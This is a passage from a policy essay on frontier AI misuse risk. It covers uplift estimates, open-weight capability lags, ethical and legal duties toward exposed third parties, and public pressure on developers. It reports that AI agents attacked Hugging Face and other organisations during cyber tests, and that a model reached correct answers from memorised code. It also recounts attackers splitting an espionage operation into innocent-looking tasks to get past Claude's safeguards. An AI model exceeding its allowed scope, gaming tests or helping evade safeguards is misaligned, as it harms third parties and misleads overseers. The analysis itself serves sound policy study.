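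Evidence about real attackers comes largely from the developers, who can see what people do on their servers. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed what *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The attackers used Claude to break a complex operation into smaller tasks and automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and calls the group GTG-1002. It said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few, and that Claude had sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

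The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders cannot verify it without the company's records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. Anthropic also has mixed motives, since the disclosure embarrassed the company but advertised its vigilance and its model's abilities. Independent security companies reported the Mexican breach, so it has more outside support, though some of the agencies deny it.

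Both cases show that malicious actors reach frontier capabilities despite developers' safeguards, which is an essential part of claim 2. They are weaker evidence about marginal risk, because Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the damage. Without Claude, a state-backed group could have hired more hackers. The uplift is the difference between the actual attacks and that alternative, in which the group might have attacked fewer targets or taken longer.

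Threat reports may also overstate the share of AI misuse that involves closed models. A developer can detect misuse of a model it hosts, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

### Rival models

By spring 2026, at least two companies had models that could complete an entire simulated attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

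Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview make a related argument. They say that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to take Anthropic's alarm at face value. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare events.

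The comparison with rivals also depends on whom a government restricts. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models. Restricting one company would avert almost no risk, because attackers would use the other's model, but restricting both may avert a lot. So the marginal risk from frontier developers as a group can be large even if each developer's is small. Claim 2 concerns the group, so open-weight models are a more important substitute than rival developers' models.

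### The open-weight gap

Several organisations have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with the closed frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills resemble those of a closed model released four months earlier.

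AISI tested the same model on short cyber tasks and on its simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a later finding of a six-to-seven-month cyber lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Capability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
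|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These figures agree reasonably well, but they hide large differences between tasks. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, a few months after Mythos Preview first did so, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On a separate test using 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did so for 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 might be enough for an attacker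 who needs to succeed only once, but one who needs a reliable tool would still prefer a frontier model.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, came closer. Anthropic ran it on the same Chrome flaws, and it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to portray a downloadable rival as dangerous.

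The security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it had tested. The model completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In Irregular's separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code, the model used memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the company examined, so those runs may overstate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software.

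Remembered code matters less when the attacker already knows where the flaw is. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

An attacker needs a model that is both capable and willing to help. A closed model may be better at hacking but refuse to help, whereas an attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's requests to develop attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI checked those answers for detail but not for correctness. For an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards, the open-weight model may already be the better tool, in which case restricting the closed model would not reduce the danger from that attacker.

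The security writer Tom Uren draws a sweeping conclusion from this progress in his headline, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, the Five Eyes, and infers that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking tools can be kept in friendly hands.

"Moot" is too strong if defenders can use the delay. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at a frontier developer and its wide availability. A four-month buffer is long enough to repair many known flaws in a browser, but probably too short to replace a hospital's old computers.

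The buffer may also depend on the frontier developers themselves. Some companies train their models partly on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. The Decoder raises this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, restricting frontier developers would slow them too, and the real delay would be longer than the measured gap. If they could make the same progress alone, they might catch up during the restriction. A government cannot tell from the past gap which would happen. AISI also says that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that followed in April 2026.

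### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the probability of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 per cent a year without a certain frontier model, and that the model has an uplift of 1.4. Half of the potential attackers have no substitute, and a restriction delays their access by four months. The averted risk is:

0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 4/12 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07 percentage points

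The model would raise the yearly risk of an attack from 1 to 1.4 per cent. Half of that increase comes from people who could use something else, so restricting the model would lower the risk by 0.2 points a year. Over four months, that is about 0.07 points, or roughly one attack prevented in 1,500 cases.

Only the uplift and the delay come from measurements, and neither measurement quite fits. The uplift is for novices using mid-2025 models, and the four-month lag is for general capability, which may not hold for biology. The trial's own uncertainty changes the answer a great deal:

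| Uplift | Averted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end of the interval) | −0.04 |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 0.07 |
| 2.62 (upper end of the interval) | 0.27 |

At the lower end of the range, the model's bad advice makes attackers less likely to succeed, so withholding the model would slightly increase the risk. At the upper end, the restriction reduces the risk by about four times as much as in the central case. The trial therefore cannot establish how large the benefit is, although it makes some benefit more likely than none.

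A small probability can still matter when the harm is enormous. If the attack would kill a million people, averting 0.07 percentage points of risk saves about 670 lives on average. If the restriction covered every frontier developer and left attackers with no substitute until the open-weight model arrived, it would avert twice as much risk, about 0.13 points. The formula leaves out any lasting protection that defenders might build during the four months, which would raise the figure further.

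The largest assumption in the example is that uplift on a task carries over to attacks. The trial measured how often people completed a laboratory exercise. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, equip a laboratory, combine the steps, release the pathogen and avoid arrest. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory, and they let participants do the tasks separately.

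AI's gains at separate steps may not multiply, because someone capable of the hardest step probably does not need help with the easy ones. If three steps were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. In the trial, the gains apparently did not multiply, since the pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly below the figure for a typical task.

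Uplift also doesn't measure how many people attempt an attack. A chatbot that makes a weapon seem achievable could tempt people who would never have studied virology, so the number of attacks could rise even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. On the other hand, overconfident amateurs might attract the attention of the police. A trial that assigns everyone the same tasks cannot measure either effect.

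Cyberattacks happen every day, so the formula for cybercrime should start from the expected number of attacks instead of the probability of an attack. Nobody has published a good estimate of cyber uplift to use in the formula.

### What 272 experts expect

Some experts think the overall danger is much greater than the 1 per cent in the example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Participants estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage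 to something like democracy.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21 per cent if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12 per cent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. About 27 per cent of participants named this category among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other.

These estimates do not measure marginal risk, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much of the risk came from frontier developers or how much would remain if attackers had only open-weight models. The category also includes both lone criminals and governments that build autonomous weapons, and a limit on public releases might not affect those governments. A cyberattack costing $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and it is presumably much more likely than a pandemic that kills a million people.

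The experts may also be too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risk, had no qualifying record of accurate forecasting, and rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues point out that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the probability at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but the tournaments defined the outcome much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

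Even if the 21 per cent estimate is right, the formula gives a modest benefit for a short delay. Spread evenly over five years, 21 per cent is about 4.6 per cent a year. That figure already includes AI's contribution, so with an uplift of 1.4, the baseline would be about 3.3 per cent and AI would add 1.3 percentage points. With the same assumptions about substitutes and delay, a restriction would reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

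The experts' estimate falls by nine points over five years when they imagine practical efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues did not say what those efforts would be, so some participants may have pictured limits on developers while others pictured better security at hospitals and banks.

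## Deciding who owes protection to people who never agreed to the risk

Even if frontier developers make attacks more likely, other people carry them out. Claim 3 is that the people exposed are still owed protection, by the developers or by the state.

### Risking other people's lives without asking

The simplest argument against the developers is that nobody gave them permission. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine being in a taxi with two family members when the driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5, though in Altman's case the stakes are far higher and nobody knows the probability of disaster. The driver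 also asks the passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

Häggström worries about AI that escapes human control, but his point about consent also applies to misuse. Someone who dies from a pathogen that a terrorist built with AI's help did not agree to the risk either.

The usual objection is that every activity imposes some risk on others. If each person could veto any risk to themselves, nobody could drive, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who have not agreed. Häggström accepts this objection and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a veto should not count as informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out without one. A veto would also block many restrictions on AI. Withholding a model that finds software flaws may leave a hospital vulnerable for longer, and its patients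 have not agreed to that.

Perhaps only large risks need consent. Häggström would not object to a one-in-10³⁰ chance of disaster, so the problem is where to set the threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2 per cent. Häggström points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. He hesitates, though, to forbid something solely because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm gives a large number.

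He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Misuse risks probably add up more slowly, since an attacker who already has one adequate model gains little from a second one like it.

Instead of individual consent, Häggström wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, reaches a similar view. The buyer of a self-driving car signs forms that protect the manufacturer, but a pedestrian it may hit does not. Sending a detailed consent form to everyone in the United States would be impractical, so Green looks to elected officials to act for the public.

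This avoids the veto problem, but it turns the argument into one about who should decide. Well-informed voters might choose to release the model, and they would then be accepting the risk on behalf of the people they outvoted and people who had no vote. Mexican taxpayers, for example, cannot vote for the US politicians who set the rules for Anthropic and OpenAI. Lack of consent is therefore a good reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it does not determine what the decision should be.

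### Nozick: prohibit the risk or pay for the harm

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked why society should ever prohibit actions that might violate somebody's rights, rather than allow them on condition that the person responsible compensates any victims. One of his answers was that people would still be afraid. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would worry about it even if you were sure of the money. He thought society could prohibit acts that people would fear despite a guarantee of compensation, and allow less frightening risks if those who imposed them paid for the damage.

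Compensation can remedy many frauds. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal $5,000, somebody can repay the victim. But compensation cannot help someone who dies in an engineered pandemic. Nozick recognized that if no payment could make up for an injury, a rule that allows people to cause it only if they compensate the victim in effect forbids causing it.

Compensating victims' families instead would fail if too many people died. US transport regulators value the prevention of one death at about $13 million. At that price, a million deaths would cost $13 trillion, which no AI company could pay. The company would go bankrupt, and most families would get almost nothing.

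Compensation can also fail for living victims. A Mexican taxpayer who suffers identity fraud in 2028 will probably be unable to show whether the criminal used records stolen in the 2026 breach, let alone whether the thief needed Claude to steal them.

Nozick's view therefore gives a reason to prohibit some risks of mass death, but it does not show that releasing a model is one of them. Every country already prohibits the attack itself. A release only makes an attack more likely, and whether people reasonably fear a particular release depends on how much it adds to the danger.

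Nozick also thought that people who make themselves safer by prohibiting a risky activity must compensate those whom the ban seriously disadvantages. His example was a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving. He limited this duty to activities that are common and important in people's lives, and training a frontier model is not one of them. A hospital's security engineer who lost access to a tool that the rest of the profession relied on would have a stronger claim to compensation.

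### Hansson: a fair system of shared risks

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson himself starts from the presumption that nobody may expose you to a risk. He makes an exception if your exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Pedestrians put up with cars because they also drive or rely on ambulances and deliveries, and because the same traffic laws apply to everyone. If pedestrians got none of the benefits of driving, the exception would not apply, even if the total benefits exceeded the total harm.

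Frontier AI passes part of this test, because someone who has never used a chatbot may still benefit from a repaired browser or, eventually, from a medicine that AI helped to discover. The system's fairness is more doubtful. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the organisations it chose a head start on repairs. Some of those repairs protect everyone who uses the same software, but a small clinic with old computers and no security team gets less of that protection, even though its patients will face the same attackers.

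Paying for the clinic's repairs could make this arrangement fairer without limiting what Anthropic may release. Hansson's criterion therefore supports conditions on releases more directly than it supports a ban. A ban would follow only if no affordable conditions could make the system work to the advantage of the people exposed.

It is also hard to show whether the criterion is met. In biology, there is too little evidence about how much current models help attackers for either side to prove its case, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would put the burden on the government. It seems reasonable to ask more of a developer when its mistake would be permanent, as with an open-weight model.

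### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

Even a small risk can be objectionable if one person takes it and another could be harmed. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) identify three roles: the person who decides whether to take a risk, the person who benefits from it, and the person who is exposed to it. They adapt a scheme by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff to describe what happens when different people hold these roles.

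| Relationship | Decides | Benefits | Exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | Developer | Passenger | Passenger | Riding in a robotaxi |
| Guarantor | Microsoft | User | Microsoft | Paying users' legal costs if its AI tools infringe copyright |
| Negative externality | Developer | Developer | Pedestrian | Running robotaxis on public roads |
| Adjudicatory | Regulator | Developer | Pedestrian | Deciding whether to allow robotaxis |

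A developer that releases a model with dangerous capabilities imposes an externality on most of the public. The developer decides whether to release the model and earns the revenue, while hospital patients bear much of the risk. This creates a moral hazard, because people take more risks when others will suffer the consequences. The hazard is weaker for pandemics, which could kill a developer's staff as easily as anyone else.

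Douglas and colleagues connect this relationship to domination, an idea from republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. Power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside. Drawing on work by Maheshwari and Nyholm, they give three conditions for a risk to be dominating:

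- The person exposed depends on the person who decides.
- The person who decides has more power.
- The person exposed cannot limit or control that power.

In their example, a robotaxi company dominates pedestrians and other drivers, who can keep its robotaxis off their roads only by campaigning for a ban. Traffic laws reduce this domination by limiting what the company may do. The company does not dominate its passengers, because they chose to ride and it is accountable to them.

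On one view, a company that both decides whether to impose a risk on others and benefits from imposing it dominates them when nothing effectively constrains it, even if the company is careful. Anthropic may have been right to withhold Mythos Preview, but hospital patients depended on its goodwill.

Douglas and colleagues think a developer's ethical obligations can also keep dependence from turning into domination. That seems too generous if nobody outside the company can enforce those obligations, because a safety policy the company can rewrite whenever it likes gives a hospital patient no control.

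A restriction would move the public from the externality relationship to the adjudicatory one, because the decision would belong to a regulator that does not profit from the release. But people would still depend on somebody else's decision, so the regulator would need clear rules and courts that could overrule it. Mandatory testing or liability could also limit a developer's arbitrary power, so the objection to domination is a strong reason to want some outside check but a weaker reason to want a restriction in particular.

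### When someone else commits the crime

A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can blame the company because its car caused the injury. In misuse, an attacker chooses to do the harm, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan object to burdening AI companies.

A supplier can still be responsible even when the attacker is fully to blame. Nozick rejected the idea that responsibility is like water in a bucket, where giving some to one person leaves less for another. For example, a court can imprison a burglar for life and also find that the guard who sold him the keys did wrong.

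A developer rarely enables misuse on purpose, so the more relevant question is what it could have foreseen. Douglas and colleagues distinguish being accountable, which means owing people an explanation, from being blameworthy. In their robotaxi example, the developer is accountable for any collision with a pedestrian. It is blameworthy only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and there were effective ways to reduce the risk that it had not used or that had failed.

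An English court applied similar reasoning to a deliberate crime in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because locking the door was meant to prevent theft. However, he had a contract with the owner, while a frontier developer has none with most of the people a hacker might harm.

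Foreseeability alone would also make too many people responsible. A maker of kitchen knives knows that someone will eventually use one to stab a person. We do not usually blame the maker, because nearly all buyers use the knives for cooking, one knife can do only limited damage, and no practical change would prevent stabbings without making the knife useless. A supplier's responsibility is greater when the possible harm is larger, when the tool gives an attacker more help, and when a workable precaution is available.

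By these standards, frontier developers have some responsibility. They test their own models for dangerous skills, and Anthropic has published accounts of criminals using Claude, so they can foresee misuse. They can also filter requests and close accounts. But they often cannot foresee which customer will attack. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case broke their operation into small tasks that could each look innocent. A developer that used good safeguards and still missed such an attack might not deserve blame, but it would have a reason to improve them.

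Mexico's lawsuit against several American gun makers is a useful comparison. Mexico sued over the weapons that reach its drug cartels, alleging that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Mexico relied on an exception to that law, but the Court held that it had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided and abetted the illegal sales, because failing to stop suspicious dealers was not the same as helping them.

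By that standard, a developer is not an accomplice merely because some of its millions of users are criminals. But claim 3 is only that a developer should take precautions to protect third parties, which is a much weaker charge than complicity.

The comparison with gun makers also fits developers of open-weight models better than developers that run models on their own servers. A gun maker loses control of a gun once it sells it, as a developer does when it publishes an open-weight model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers provides a new service to the attacker with each request, and can stop providing it. But an open-weight developer has to consider misuse before release, because it will not have another chance to prevent it.

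### The cheapest cost avoider

A government can also ask who should take precautions without first settling who is to blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Roughly, this means placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Calabresi was writing about accidents, but one can also ask who could prevent a deliberate attack most cheaply.

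**The victim** is the cheapest cost avoider for much voice-clone fraud, because calling back costs almost nothing, but not for the other harms.

The attacker could avoid the harm at no expense by not attacking. The law should certainly punish attackers, but holding them responsible protects people only if the police can find them and the threat of punishment deters them. The police can do little to a foreign intelligence service, and prison is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to die.

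The software maker can repair a flaw once for all its customers, which is far cheaper than having each hospital defend itself. It can also use AI to look for flaws before selling the product. But if a hospital cannot or does not install the repair, the hospital or its funder may be better placed to prevent an attack.

**The DNA supplier** can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying. This works whichever AI model the attacker used, if any, and inconveniences few honest customers. For attacks that require made-to-order DNA, suppliers are probably the cheapest cost avoiders. But an attacker could look for a supplier that does not screen orders, split an order among several companies, or design a sequence that screening does not recognise. Screening is much less useful if only some suppliers do it.

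The AI developer usually learns about a new capability before anyone else, and one filter can cover all the users of a model it hosts. The developer may be the cheapest cost avoider for attacks that rely on that model, especially during the months when no open-weight model is as good. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, the filter may hinder honest users more than it hinders attackers.

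The cost of a precaution includes the useful work it prevents. Suppose that a certain kind of attack would do £100 million of damage a year, and that either a software maker or an AI developer could stop it. The software maker would spend £20 million fixing its software. The AI developer could build a filter for £2 million, but the filter would block £30 million worth of legitimate security research. The total cost of the filter is £32 million, so the software maker is the cheaper avoider even though it would spend ten times as much.

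No single party can prevent every harm most cheaply, and the best protection against some attacks may come from several parties together. AI developers are strong candidates for providing protection when the harm depends on their models and their safeguards work. Even then, Calabresi's reasoning supports liability more naturally than restriction, because a company that has to pay for the harm can decide for itself whether to filter, delay or release. But liability is inadequate for a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for, so the state may have to act beforehand.

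### The state's duty to protect life

European human rights law gives people a claim against the state even when a private person threatens their lives. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988, a London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have acted on earlier warnings.

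The judgment quoted in Global Health Rights' *Osman v. United Kingdom* sets a demanding test. The authorities must have known, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people from another person's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. In a passage reproduced in Police Human Rights Resources' *Osman v. The United Kingdom (Application no. 87/1997/871/1083)*, the judges added that the duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. The family lost on this point because the police did not have clear enough evidence that the family's lives were in danger.

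The test fits AI misuse badly. If the police learned that a named hacker was about to shut down the ventilators at a particular hospital, they would have to act. But a general expectation that someone will use a model to make a pathogen does not identify a victim or an immediate attack. Courts may also read the duty narrowly. *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?* (Briggs, 2022) finds that judges in Strasbourg and the UK repeatedly praise the right to life as fundamental but undermine the duty with a "restrictive triage".

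The European court's approach to dangerous industries is more promising. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, including through licensing and supervision. This duty protects everyone who might be in danger, even if nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed.

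Someone could argue that training or releasing a dangerous model is also such an activity. But the methane threatened people without anybody committing a crime, and the warning concerned a specific site. Even if the court accepted the comparison, governments would have considerable freedom in how they protect people. They might meet the duty through mandatory testing or stronger hospital security, without restricting releases.

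American constitutional law is much narrower. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a father had beaten his son so badly that the boy suffered permanent injuries. Social workers had received complaints about the abuse and had reason to believe them, but they had not removed the boy from his father's custody. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits what the state itself may do to people and generally does not require it to protect them from private violence.

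An American who suffers from an AI-assisted attack therefore cannot normally claim that the government violated the Constitution by leaving developers unrestricted. But Congress may choose to protect people. LSU Law Center's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Dept. of Soc. Serv* explains that a statute can create a special duty towards a particular group, and that a state can accept liability for failing to protect someone. *DeShaney* concerns what people can demand in court, which may be less than a government morally owes them.

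In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 applies only to public authorities, but private companies do nearly all AI development. In September 2026 Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* criticises the law for mainly holding users of AI systems responsible rather than their designers, and for leaving regulators unable to stop a release even if they consider the risk unacceptable. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee also found that existing laws do not assign obligations to those best placed to deal with risks at source. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's, although it concerns who can prevent the harm rather than who can do so most cheaply.

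The committee wants everyone in the supply chain, including developers, to take precautions in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee also wants systems with a high risk of harming human rights to need approval before release, and a regulator with the power to forbid or withdraw them. It would ban the development of very powerful AI that might escape human control.

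These proposals would give the public a much stronger claim against developers. But the committee most closely examined discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty of challenging decisions made with AI, and did not base its proposals mainly on cyberattacks or engineered pathogens. Its proposed ban concerns loss of control rather than misuse. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, also told the committee that it did not think the privacy problems were insurmountable under current law.

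Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the government was due to reply by 14 November 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee and wants stronger regulation, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

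## Testing public pressure as a check

If public pressure reliably makes carelessness costly for developers, claim 4 is false, because pressure is a milder check than restriction.

Pressure can reach a developer by four main routes:

| Route | What people must be able to see | Whom the developer must fear losing |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | The harm, and whose product contributed to it | Paying customers |
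| Employees object | What the company is doing internally | Staff it cannot easily replace |
| Journalists expose | Evidence that a reporter can check | Readers who are customers, recruits or investors |
| Voters move politicians | A harm they care about enough to vote on | Politicians who would otherwise leave it alone |

Customers have little power over misuse because the victims are usually third parties. If someone uses an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, patients who don't subscribe to the model can't put pressure on its developer by cancelling, and the attacker may be a customer who is satisfied with the product.

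Employees see more than outsiders do, and few people have their skills. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, thinks only a few thousand experts know how to pursue AI that surpasses humans. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He had given the group the same amount earlier that year. Staff can evidently influence how an executive spends money on politics, but stopping a release would cost the company much more than canceling a donation.

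Journalists depend on their readers to act, and voters depend on politicians, who often act by passing laws. If voters persuade Congress to forbid dangerous releases, that is a restriction, so their success is no evidence that restriction is unnecessary. Public pressure counts against claim 4 only when it leads developers to change voluntarily or politicians to respond with something milder.

To judge whether public pressure worked in a particular case, we can ask whether the developer changed its behavior, how quickly, whether the change lasted, and whether it came before the harm. We also need to know whether the pressure caused the change, since a company may have its own reasons for doing what the public wants.

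### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can post images publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. In one case, Grok altered a schoolgirl's before-school selfie to show her in a bikini.

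Grok posted the images publicly, so outsiders could count them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated for the New York Times, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that Grok posted them over nine days.

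The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. It estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Its total is higher than the newspaper's partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children.

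xAI made its first concession on 9 January, when it limited the feature to paying users. This may have reduced the number of images, but it also made undressing strangers a benefit of subscribing. On 14 January the company added technical limits on edits that undress people. Neither step fully solved the problem. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), published on 1 February, reports that people without a subscription could still use Grok to edit images and digitally undress people.

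Governments probably had more influence on the second concession than individual users did. The concession followed criticism from the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, who called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. A government that blocks a product can take away a whole country's users at once, far more than one angry user can by leaving. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that on 22 January the UK government was still pressing X to comply fully with British law.

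It is hard to say exactly how much public complaints and official threats each contributed, because ministers were reacting to the same images as everyone else. But the threat of official action gave xAI a stronger reason to change than complaints alone. A company can also reverse a voluntary limit, whereas it cannot lift the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which The National Law Review reports applies from 2 December 2026.

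xAI made changes within 16 days, but they were partial and came after Grok had made about 3 million images. This was a favourable case for public pressure. The images were public, everyone knew which company was responsible, and xAI could have switched the feature off. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen does so in private, and the public may never learn which model they used.

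### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses that followed

The breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, showed the public what AI agents could do to a real company's computers, although it was not a case of misuse.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

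OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported halting external cyber tests and pausing some riskier training for several weeks.

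Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after both companies had announced these measures. He had worked on training models at both companies and reportedly gave up unvested shares, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. His post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. More than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

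Coxon's post therefore cannot explain the August pauses. Public alarm about the breach may have contributed, but both companies had a more direct reason to stop, since they had found that their agents were attacking real organisations. OpenAI's discovery still depended on an outside company, Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and made it public. A small clinic might not have noticed, or might have been too embarrassed to tell anyone.

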